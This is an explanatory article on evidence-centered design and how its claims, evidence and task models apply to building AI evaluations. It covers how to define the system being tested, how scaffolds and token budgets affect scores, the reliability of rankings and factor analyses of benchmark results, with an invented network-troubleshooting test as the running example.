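# Evidence-centered design for building AI evaluations

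## What evidence-centered design is

Evidence-centered design (ECD) is a method for designing tests. Before writing any questions, designers write down what they want to claim about a test-taker, what behaviour would support that claim, and what kinds of task would bring out that behaviour. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed the method at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that produces the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. A few researchers have since used it to examine or build tests of AI systems.

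Evidence-centered design addresses a problem that all tests share. A score records how someone did on a few tasks, but people read it as a measure of an underlying ability, which testers call the construct and nobody can observe directly. Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond (2003), in *On the Structure of Educational Assessments*, describe testing as watching what students "say, do, or make in a few particular circumstances" and inferring what they can do more generally. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation and use of the scores.

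Interpreting a test score can go wrong in ordinary ways. *The Architecture of Inference* (Getting Smart, 2025) retells an example Mislevy used to give, in which two people take a chemistry test written in German. One is an expert chemist who is still learning German, and the other is a German undergraduate. Both could get the same low mark, the chemist because of weak German and the undergraduate because of weak chemistry, and you couldn't tell from the mark alone which weakness caused it.

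In their *Obituary* (2025) of Mislevy, Levy and Almond trace evidence-centered design to conversations among three colleagues in his office at ETS in 1995. The three wanted one language for describing tests as different as the GRE and HyDrive, a computer system that trained mechanics to trace faults in aircraft hydraulics. Computers were about to capture far more of what test-takers did, and new school standards would call for tests of several abilities at once, so designers needed a way to tell when well-studied methods would still work and when they needed new ones. Mislevy and Haertel report in *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* that ETS and the networking company Cisco have both used the method. Snow, Fulkerson and colleagues describe its application to a state science test in *Leveraging Evidence-Centered Design in Large-Scale Test Development* (2010).

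### The test as an argument

Validity researchers already treated the interpretation of a score as an argument that someone has to defend. But for about half a century, developers built traditional tests from manuals and specifications and checked validity afterwards, as Arieli-Attali, Ward and colleagues (2019) note in *The Expanded Evidence-Centered Design (e-ECD) for Learning and Assessment Systems*. ECD moves the argument to the start of the design process. Its order of questions comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who proposed in 1994 that designers ask what knowledge or skill to assess, then what behaviour would reveal it, then what tasks would elicit that behaviour.

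Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, take the parts of the argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and illustrate them with a car theft. The claim is the statement someone wants to defend, in this case that the defendant stole a particular red car. The data are the observations that support it, here that a witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after the theft. The warrant is the general reason why such data support such a claim, which is that car thieves tend to drive away in the cars they steal. An alternative explanation is another account that fits the same data, such as a friend having lent the defendant a different red car that day.

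The data from a test include the features of each task as well as the response. Mislevy and Riconscente describe a pupil, Sue, who works through subtraction problems, some of which require borrowing and some borrowing across zeros. The warrant is that pupils will probably solve a problem if they have mastered every operation it requires. A tester can learn little from one wrong answer without knowing which operations the problem required. The pattern of Sue's right and wrong answers over several kinds of problem can show which operation she has not mastered.

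### Five layers of work

Mislevy and Riconscente divide the work into five layers, a metaphor from architecture and software. A testing programme can switch from human to automated scoring of essays without changing its claims about the writers, just as a building's owner can replace the furniture without touching the foundations. The layers run from the subject matter to the live test, though designers normally go back and forth between them. Mislevy and Haertel use BioKIDS, a school science project, to illustrate what each layer produces.

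In domain analysis, designers gather information about the subject: its concepts, tools and notations, the situations in which people use them, and what good work looks like. They also have to decide what they think ability in the subject consists of, because a designer who sees mathematics as a stock of procedures will set different tasks from one who looks for the reasoning behind an answer. This stage produces organised information but no test yet. For BioKIDS, one useful piece was the US National Research Council's list of five essential features of classroom inquiry, four of which involve students using evidence to create and justify explanations.

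Domain modeling turns this information into an argument in ordinary prose. One common product is a design pattern, a form with a slot for each part of the argument. The BioKIDS pattern for "formulating scientific explanations from evidence" names the target skill and lists other skills a task may demand, such as knowledge of the biology involved. It suggests work that students could produce, from matching a claim to its evidence in a multiple-choice item to writing an explanation, and qualities to look for in that work, such as whether the data they cite are relevant. Every task must contain evidence and a claim, but the amount of prompting can vary. The pattern has a slot for other skills because they can provide alternative explanations for a student's performance. A pupil who knows too little biology may fail the task and still be good at reasoning from evidence. Messick calls differences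 in scores that come from such sources construct-irrelevant variance.

The conceptual assessment framework is the blueprint, in which designers replace the prose with variables, scoring rules, statistical models and task specifications. The BioKIDS designers chose several ability variables to track content knowledge separately from inquiry skills such as building explanations and analysing data.

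During implementation, developers finish the tasks, settle the scoring rules, and estimate the statistical parameters from pilot data. The BioKIDS team used its one design pattern to write both an easy multiple-choice item about a biologist's observations of birds and a hard open question about a pond whose small fish all die of a disease. Both items rest on the same argument, although they look unrelated.

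Delivery is the stage in which students take the test. Four processes select a task, present it, score the response and accumulate the evidence. This stage produces the students' work, their scores and the reports.

### The models in the blueprint

A "model" in ECD is a specification, not an AI model. Three such models form the core of the conceptual assessment framework, and two more specify how the pieces fit together as a test.

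The competency model lists the abilities that designers want to measure and describes how they relate to each other. Many writers call it the student model or the proficiency model. It may have a single variable, such as overall skill in arithmetic, or separate but connected variables for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing fractions. Each value of a variable, such as "high" on dividing fractions, stands for a claim about what a pupil can do.

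A task model specifies a family of tasks. Designers list the features that must stay fixed and the ones they may deliberately vary, which are called task model variables. They also choose the work product, which is what the test-taker produces for scoring, such as a ticked box, an essay or a log of actions. The tasks should draw on the target ability and as little else as possible. Arieli-Attali and colleagues point out that the reading in a fractions test must be easy enough not to stop pupils from showing what they know.

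The evidence model links abilities to tasks and has two parts. Evidence rules turn a work product into observable variables, which are scored features such as "answer correct" or "cites relevant data". The measurement model combines these variables from many tasks into an estimate of each ability. A simple total of right answers is one measurement model, and Mislevy and Riconscente accept it when all the items give fairly independent evidence about the same ability. Complex tasks usually need a more elaborate model.

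The assembly model specifies how many tasks a test needs, in what mix, and how accurate the estimates must be. In *The Essence of ECD*, Shute shows why the mix matters with the example of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, who plays best on clay. An assessor who watched him only on clay might overrate his overall ability, and one who watched him only on grass would underrate it. Last, the presentation model specifies whether test-takers do the tasks on paper, on a computer or as a hands-on activity.

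### From claim to task, and from response to claim

Design runs from the competency model through the evidence model to the task model. Scoring runs in the opposite direction. The test-taker responds to a task, the evidence rules turn the response into observable variables, and the measurement model uses those variables to update the estimate of ability, which supports or weakens the claim. Shute draws the two directions as opposite arrows across the three models, but warns that real designers work on all three at once.

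Levy and Almond express the reversal in probabilities. Let θ stand for ability and x for the scored responses. A statistical model gives p(x | θ), the probability of those responses from someone with that ability. The tester already has x and wants to know p(θ | x), the probability of each level of ability given the responses. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is what the tester believed before seeing any responses. Suppose that half a class has mastered borrowing, that pupils who have mastered it solve a certain problem nine times in ten, and that the others solve it three times in ten. Among the pupils who solve it, the share who have mastered borrowing is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), so one right answer raises the tester's estimate that a pupil has mastered borrowing from 50% to 75%.

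Mislevy thought that inference in testing was Bayesian by nature, even when the tester reports an ordinary estimate with a standard error. But he held, following the evidence scholar David Schum, that Bayes' rule is not enough. A statistical model contains only the possibilities its builders thought of. If nobody considered that pupils might copy from each other, no calculation will raise the probability of copying. Statistics therefore cannot replace the written argument, which lists alternative explanations.

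An anonymous reviewer asked Mislevy and Haertel whether ECD was just new words for existing practice. They partly agree, since thousands of researchers had built innovative tests without it, and a new vocabulary could slow down people working on an established test that runs well. They defend ECD mainly for new kinds of test, which have no existing process to copy. They worked on the method themselves and offer no measured comparison. Still, their case should be strongest for AI systems that act on their own, because these are very unfamiliar test-takers.

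### How AI benchmarks usually come about

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that developers can compare systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard benchmark as a curated selection of questions and answers. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the system, collects its responses and scores them. Some benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that act in steps. At each step, a language model issues a command or uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the code, tools and instructions around the model that make this possible.

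Benchmarks are commonly made in nearly the reverse order of ECD. A team collects a dataset, often from existing material such as exam questions. It then chooses a metric, often the percentage of correct answers, and names the ability afterwards. According to *Quantifying construct validity*, researchers then mostly report the score as if it were the ability, so a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. Nobody has to write down a warrant or ask whether the same problems were in the model's training data. *ECBD* (2024), which adapts ECD to language benchmarks, found more description than justification of design choices in the three benchmarks it examined.

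*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, uses a chain of reasoning much like ECD's, which links a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric, and a claim about the phenomenon. If the link between task and phenomenon is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Some benchmark makers start from the claim. The makers of L2-Bench, which tests how well AI systems can design language teaching, began with a hierarchy of competencies and then wrote tasks for each competency, with a target of more than 1,000 tasks (*Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education*, 2026).

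A benchmark that began as a dataset can still be a good one. Mislevy and colleagues meant their framework for analysing existing tests as well as designing new ones, so a critic can reconstruct the missing argument later and check whether the tasks support it. By then, though, the tasks may be hard to change.

### An invented example: finding faults in a network

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent can find faults in a small computer network. A team would usually collect questions from networking exams, count the correct answers and label the score "network troubleshooting". An agent could do well on these questions by reciting textbook definitions and still fail to find the one computer with a wrong address.

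Designers who use ECD would begin with a claim, perhaps this one: given a user's complaint, the agent can locate a single fault in an unfamiliar office network and name its cause. They simulate a network with a router, a switch, a file server and three computers, and plant one fault in it, such as a mistyped address or a disabled port on the switch. The agent gets a message that one of the computers cannot reach the file server. It may run commands on any device, and it finishes with a short report that names the faulty device and the cause. Each model has its part:

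| Model | Its part in the invented network test |
| --- | --- |
| Competency model | Designers define skill at network troubleshooting, with two components: locating a fault and identifying its cause. |
| Evidence model | Evidence rules turn the agent's report and its log of commands into facts such as "fault correctly located: yes or no", and a measurement model combines those facts over many networks. |
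| Task model | Every task has one planted fault and one complaint, while the number of devices and the kind of fault vary. |
| Assembly model | Designers settle on thirty networks, with a set share for each size and each kind of fault. |
| Presentation model | The agent reads the complaint as text and works through a command line. |

Human trainees take tests in the same subject. *Design and Discovery in Educational Assessment* illustrates ECD with the Cisco Networking Academy, a worldwide programme that teaches information technology partly through online assessments. According to Getting Smart, the academy's simulated lab logs a trainee's decisions and corrections, so assessors can judge how the trainee reached the repair as well as the final answer. The command log in the invented test would serve the same purpose.

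Suppose the agent locates the fault in only 12 of the 30 networks. It may be poor at troubleshooting, or the harness may have cut off long command outputs before the line that contains the clue. Designers who had written down both explanations in advance would have set the harness to record every cut, and could check whether the failures cluster in the networks where the agent never saw that line.

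## Deciding who or what is being tested

Designers of a test for an AI agent have to decide what counts as part of the agent. They don't face this question with a trainee taking a networking exam, who is one person and can come back next month as the same person for another exam, though they may have to decide whether to allow notes. The agent in the invented network test consists of a language model, its instructions, a scaffold, a command line and a limit on how long it may work, and changing any of these could change how many faults it finds. Fauss (2025) makes the general point in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* that a benchmark result depends on both the model and how it was used.

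The examinee is the person or system that a test's claims are about. In an AI evaluation, it is a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and computing budget, which designers must state. Under *ECBD*, designers name the intended "test takers" before they decide which capabilities to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates attributes that identify a system, such as its name and version, from background conditions, such as its settings, tools and computing budget. But changing the budget can matter as much as changing the version, so the definition of the examinee should include both.

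### Five candidates

The narrowest possible examinee is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who holds the file can check that the weights are the same from one test to the next. But weights do nothing until someone loads them into software, chooses settings and writes a prompt, so a score supports a claim about the weights only if it holds up across many such choices. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so outside testers can't make all these choices. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, concludes that no model-only score is available for closed models. Open weights don't remove the difficulty. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes running open models through several hosting companies. Some returned cut-off answers, and one did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed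 the same at all three levels.

When the examinee is a model with a fixed prompt, its score supports a claim about how well the model answers questions of that kind when asked in that way. The tester can test the same examinee again next month by keeping the dated model version, the prompt's wording and the sampling settings, which control how random the output is. Epoch AI runs its own tests with no standing instructions and uses each model's default temperature, which is one of those settings. A provider could change the default, so it is safer to record the temperature as a number.

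An agent also needs a scaffold, tools and a budget, usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agent is the smallest unit that could take the invented network test, and its score supports a claim about the whole combination. Retesting the same agent requires pinning the version of every part. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. It reports that three entries from different dates, each with the same named scaffold and the same named model, solved 198, 277 and 314 issues.

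A deployed product bundles all these parts, and the vendor can change them without notice. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that one public name may lead to different configurations depending on the time, user, region or account tier. Outsiders see only the outputs and whatever the provider discloses. A score therefore supports a claim about a particular period, such as what customers with a standard account got in the first week of March. Rerunning the tasks in April may reveal a change but can't prove that nothing changed. A buyer might instead treat the changing service as what is being tested, much as one judges a repair firm whose staff come and go, but claims about it require regular retesting.

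A tester can also give a model a persona, for example by telling the invented agent to act as a nervous technician in the first week of the job. The score then supports a claim about how the model performs in that role. The model might miss a fault only because it is playing the part, so the score is poor evidence of what it can do otherwise. To test the same examinee next month, the tester needs the same model and role description, and has to test at the same point in the conversation in case the role fades. Mild role instructions can also end up in ordinary tests. According to Epoch AI, one OpenAI testing library includes a message telling some models that they are a helpful assistant, but omits it for OpenAI's reasoning models.

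### The intended use settles the choice

None of these candidates is right for every test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of governments that works on AI measurement, recommends that evaluators decide on their purpose first, because it shapes every later decision. The invented network test could serve at least three purposes.

A company that wants to buy a helpdesk agent should test the product as sold, on the kind of account it would use and with the budget it would pay for. If the vendor's scaffold suits the vendor's model unusually well, that should count in the product's favour, because the buyer gets the benefit.

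A team that plans to write its own scaffold instead needs to know which of two models is better at troubleshooting. One product's score isn't enough to determine this. The team should run both models through several scaffolds, with the same networks and budget, and look for a difference that persists across scaffolds.

A security team may want to know how much an intruder could learn about an unfamiliar network with the model's help. The examinee is then the model with the best prompts, scaffold and tools the team can find, a large budget and several attempts. A success supports the claim that the model can do at least this much, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since a better setup might have worked.

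In the invented test, one model might find 12 of 30 faults when tested as a product, an average of 16 across four scaffolds, and 25 with the best help. All three scores could be correct, but it would be a mistake to cite the 12 as reassurance about the intruder.

### How far scores move when only the set-up changes

A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web searches and reading files. Each combination of model and scaffold got three attempts per question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a simple loop of thinking and acting and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. Starace, who registered the hypotheses in advance,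 had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results on the harder questions contradicted this.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs spoiled by a software error on the provider's side. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the tools may explain part of the difference.

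Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points. But different teams built the Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries with different amounts of effort, so the scaffold may not account for the whole 29.8-point range.

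In small experiments, chance variation can look like a scaffold effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which GPT-4o's score fell from 0.667 to 0.400 after one scaffold setting was changed. Each score came from only 15 tasks. Another model's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, half as large a change, when it was rerun with an identical configuration.

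More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the evaluation group METR compared two developers' coding products with its own general scaffolds. Claude Code beat the general scaffold in 50.7% of resampled datasets with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Prompt wording seems to matter less on simple quizzes. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and got averages between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, that spread could be due to chance.

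The effect of budget depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran six models on five benchmarks, five times per task in each of two conditions. Models could submit many answers, and one correct answer counted as success on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
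| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems and varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and 8.3 points when it was not. Such feedback is also part of the conditions under which the model is tested, and few real users could provide it.

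Models also differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the reasoning budget from low to high added 23.6 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, while GPT-5.4's scores varied by no more than 3.7 points across all settings. In cybersecurity, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. Yet *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget brought one model negligible gains on Cybench, another set of security tasks. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of budget for the specific model and tasks they are evaluating.

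### One set-up for all, or the best for each

Elicitation means finding a set-up that brings out what a trained model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as breaking a task into steps in the prompt, giving the model access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

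For dangerous capabilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would put into improving a model's performance. It acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and leaves open how much effort is enough.

Evaluators therefore disagree about whether to compare models using the same set-up for all of them or the best one for each. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. It recommends using leading products to find out what the most capable systems can do. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) supports standardisation for rankings, on the grounds that a clever scaffold will rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one.

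That argument works less well for models of similar strength, because every scaffold suits some models better than others. METR's preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with a simple loop and GPT-5 with a scaffold that proposes and rates several actions at each step. Liu and colleagues found two scaffolds that ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o. ECBD's adaptation module is partly meant to avoid such unequal conditions. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way, but standardise prompts and settings only as far as the purpose requires. When the purpose is comparison, a reasonable compromise is to spend the same hours and computing budget preparing each model, using practice tasks that don't appear in the test.

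The dispute turns largely on whether a good fit between model and scaffold counts as ability or as error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put this into a formula. Let V stand for variance, the amount of spread in performance that comes from each source. The reliability of a ranking of models, from 0 to 1, is then

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

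where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. The "model × scaffold" term captures how much particular models benefit from particular scaffolds. More tasks shrink the other error terms but leave this one untouched. If it equals the variance between models and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are. For someone ranking complete systems, the same variance moves to the top of the fraction and counts as ability.

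Hardy and colleagues applied this analysis to nine agent benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153. In such cases, a team comparing models would do better to add scaffolds than tasks. The individual estimates are uncertain, though, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

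### Too few examinees, and too closely related

Designers also need examinees to find out how good their tasks are. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the chance of success on an item from the examinee's ability and the item's properties. A common version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates examinees just above that difficulty from those just below. Estimating a and b for every item takes many examinees of varied ability. A testing company can recruit hundreds of students. Hardy and colleagues had between 13 and 34 models per benchmark, many from the same few developers.

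Counting every combination of model and scaffold as an examinee makes the sample look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues could identify a single model for 61 of the 134 SWE-bench Verified entries, and those 61 used 30 different models and 34 different scaffolds.

A hundred runs of one agent on one network show how consistent that agent is, but not whether the network separates strong agents from weak ones. If results from the same model have a correlation of r, n runs give as much information about an item's average success rate across models as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models would. With r at 0.8, a hundred runs equal about 1.25 models, and further runs add almost nothing. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring one agent's reliability, provided the analysis treats them as related. Starace calculated margins of error by resampling whole questions and keeping all the attempts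 at each one together.

Some researchers work around small samples with statistical assumptions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses prior probabilities to stabilize its IRT estimates, so the results depend partly on those priors. IRT also assumes that answers to different items are independent once ability is known. A model can violate this assumption even if it has no memory between items. In the invented test, for example, an agent that misreads one command's output will fail every network where the clue appears in that output. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for such patterns by placing models and items in a shared space, where a model is more likely to succeed on items closer to it.

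Item statistics also go out of date as the population changes. Liu and colleagues calculated an internal consistency of 0.994 across all 134 SWE-bench Verified entries, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.475 among the top ten. Issues that all or none of the top ten solved had an average discrimination of 2.52, compared with 1.82 for issues that only some of them solved, because the first group distinguished old systems from new ones. A designer who kept the items with the highest discrimination would have kept many that no longer separated the top ten.

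### What to report

A score needs a description of its examinee precise enough for someone else to reconstruct it, or to see why they can't. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, separates facts about the model from facts about the system built around it. Hardware belongs in the record too. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. For the invented network test, a report might read:

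| Item | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | Choosing a helpdesk agent to buy |
| Model and access | Named product, standard business account, tested 2–6 March; vendor does not disclose the model version |
| Instructions | Vendor's default, plus the complaint text; no added role |
| Scaffold and tools | Vendor's scaffold, version unknown; command line on every device, no web search |
| Budget and hardware | 2 million tokens and 30 minutes per network; 8 GB of memory |
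| Attempts and feedback | Three attempts per network, scored separately; no feedback |
| Preparation | One day of set-up on ten practice networks, none of them in the test |

Where the budget might limit performance, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores over a range of budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower bound. AISI tracks progress in cybersecurity at a constant 2.5 million tokens so that successive models are comparable, and also tests much larger budgets to see what the models can achieve. However, AISI found that two recent models solved nearly all of its longest tasks even at the constant budget, so the trend won't stay informative indefinitely.

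## The competency model: stating what a score will claim

Once designers have defined the examinee, they have to write down what they want to claim about it. These claims go into the competency model, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, the relations between variables, and a claim for every value.

The values can be numbers on a scale or labels such as "low" and "high". In the simplest case Mislevy and Riconscente describe, the model has one variable, the share of tasks of some kind that a student is likely to get right. Testers never know a value for certain, so they give each possible value a probability.

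Shute, Kim and Razzouk build a competency model for tennis in which overall skill depends on footwork, serve and stroke, and stroke depends on forehand and backhand. They stress that the variables mean nothing until designers state how the variables relate. They give footwork the most weight because a good stroke requires it. A player with a strong stroke and serve but poor footwork therefore gets an overall estimate between low and medium, whereas a simple average would be above medium.

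A competency model can be confused with a list of topics, a set of task categories, or a metric. A list of topics, such as addressing and routing, does not state what anyone can do with them. Task categories sort the questions, for example into networks with a mistyped address and those with a disabled port. An agent may need the same abilities for both categories, and several abilities for either one. A metric, such as the percentage of faults found, summarises what happened on the test. A competency claim also covers networks outside the test, so it can be false even if the percentage is correct.

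### Two abilities for the network test

The first sketch of the invented network test divided troubleshooting into locating a fault and identifying its cause. Those are really two parts of the answer. An agent that doesn't know the right commands could fail at both, and so could one that knows every command but checks devices at random. Designers who want to know why an agent fails could measure these abilities instead:

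| Ability | Value | Invented claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning a diagnosis | High | In at least 80% of unfamiliar office networks with one fault, the agent chooses checks that narrow down the cause, even when the complaint is misleading. |
| Planning a diagnosis | Medium | The agent reaches 80% only when the complaint points to the right part of the network. |
| Planning a diagnosis | Low | The agent falls short of 80% even when the complaint is accurate. |
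| Knowing device commands | High | Without a reference sheet, the agent writes a working command and reads the output correctly for at least 80% of routine requests. |
| Knowing device commands | Low | The agent falls short of 80% without a reference sheet. |

Locating the fault and naming its cause become observable variables, which give evidence about both abilities.

Designers also have to state how the two abilities relate. Suppose half of all agents plan well. If the abilities are unrelated, learning that an agent has good command knowledge leaves the probability that it plans well at 50%. If the designers assume that 80% of agents with good command knowledge also plan well, the same result raises the probability to 80% before the agent has planned anything. This saves testing time if the assumption is true, but if it is false, the designers will report that some agents plan well when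 they don't.

### Abilities the test is not about

Mislevy and Riconscente distinguish focal abilities, which the claim is about, from additional abilities, which the task also requires. Designers can assume that examinees have an additional ability, measure it along with the focal one, or remove the need for it. For example, if a physics test isn't about remembering formulas, designers can give students a formula sheet.

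In the invented test, designers might assume that the agent can read a complaint in English, and they might measure its command knowledge together with its planning. A buyer interested only in planning could give every agent a command reference. Designers need to be more careful about their assumptions when testing machines than when testing people. Few testers would check whether a technician can still use a result from fifty commands ago, but some agents may fail because they can't.

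Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, which tests models on the facts about a language that early reading lessons rely on. They built 135 items on Kiswahili from Kenyan curriculum documents, teacher guides and pupils' books, and 137 items on English from British ones. All the questions are in English. One question is how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for in the Kiswahili word "fedha" (the answer is one). If the question had been in Kiswahili, a wrong answer could have meant either that the model lacked this knowledge or that it misread the question.

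The best models scored above 90% in both languages. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a phone or tablet, scored 91.7% on English but 51.9% on Kiswahili. Trouble reading questions in Kiswahili can't explain that gap, but the two sets of items differ, and one may be harder. The design assumes that models can follow questions in English, which is least certain for the smallest models, one of which got only 27% of the English items right.

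The benchmark's questions are in English. Answering questions about a language in English is easier than working in that language, so Lelièvre and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what models would score if the questions were in Kiswahili. Comprehension of Kiswahili would be a focal ability for a tutor that talks to children in it, but this benchmark gives no evidence about that ability. The items also test only recall. A model could know the spelling rules and still write a story full of words that pupils can't yet read. Lelièvre and colleagues are developing two further tests, one of spotting such words and one of writing without them.

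### Where the abilities come from

Designers can take competencies from the requirements of a job. L2-Bench and a Russian pedagogy benchmark, for instance, both start from teaching competencies. For the network test, a description of helpdesk work would supply abilities that the buyer cares about. But people who write job standards have human applicants in mind and leave out abilities they expect of any adult, such as stopping when a repair is making things worse. Designers would have to add these themselves.

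Theories of human thinking are a second source. They also predict which abilities go together, but those predictions may fail for machines. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, sorted 37 benchmarks by the human ability each seemed to test, then compared how the benchmarks ranked 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most of the benchmarks for understanding text ranked the models similarly. The three summarisation benchmarks fell into three separate clusters, although people who understand a text well can usually summarise it. One common-sense benchmark had rank correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with two others.

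These models are small and old, and low correlations can also come from poor benchmarks. Two of the summarisation sets are in Chinese and one is in English, which may explain part of the split. Still, the results make the 80% assumption in the network test risky. Technicians who know the commands have usually learned them by repairing networks, but a model may have learned them from manuals.

### How many abilities show up in AI scores

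The remaining source is the scores of AI systems. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. If the models that are good at coding are also good at law, one variable may account for both.

Many recent analyses find one dominant dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines cybersecurity, which is closer to the network test, and reports that one dimension explains 95% of the variance across 23 tasks, though with only ten models. In tests of human abilities, the figure is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

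Researchers who find a second dimension disagree about what it is. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, describes a general dimension and a second one that separates subject areas. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 54 benchmarks for agents, the second dimension reflects the scaffold around the model and accounts for 10% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls what remains beyond the general dimension "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

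Other studies count more dimensions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) settles on four, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites earlier studies that found three and eight. Zhu points out that the count depends on both the data and the rule for when to stop adding factors.

The dominant factor may partly reflect something other than ability, such as when a model was released. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise together. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages because both increase with age.

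*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* suggests that the factor is largely a proxy for model size. In an ordinary analysis of results from 4,395 models, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When the analysis transformed the scores and included model size, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of it. But the same transformation without model size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The change therefore seems to come mainly from the transformation, which weakens the case that the single factor reflected model size.

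Even if a single factor dominates, a finer model can still be useful. Zhu's four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use did not form a separate factor. Still, three factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one did when the prediction method was linear. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better.

Factor analysis can therefore help decide whether separate scores would distinguish the models that exist now. It can't show which claims a buyer needs, or prove that two abilities are the same. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of dimensions visible in a set of scores is only a lower bound on the true number, since an ability doesn't show up if no benchmark tests it or if the models barely differ on it. Ten agents might show a single factor on the invented network test even if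 a command reference greatly improved one weak agent's score and didn't help another.

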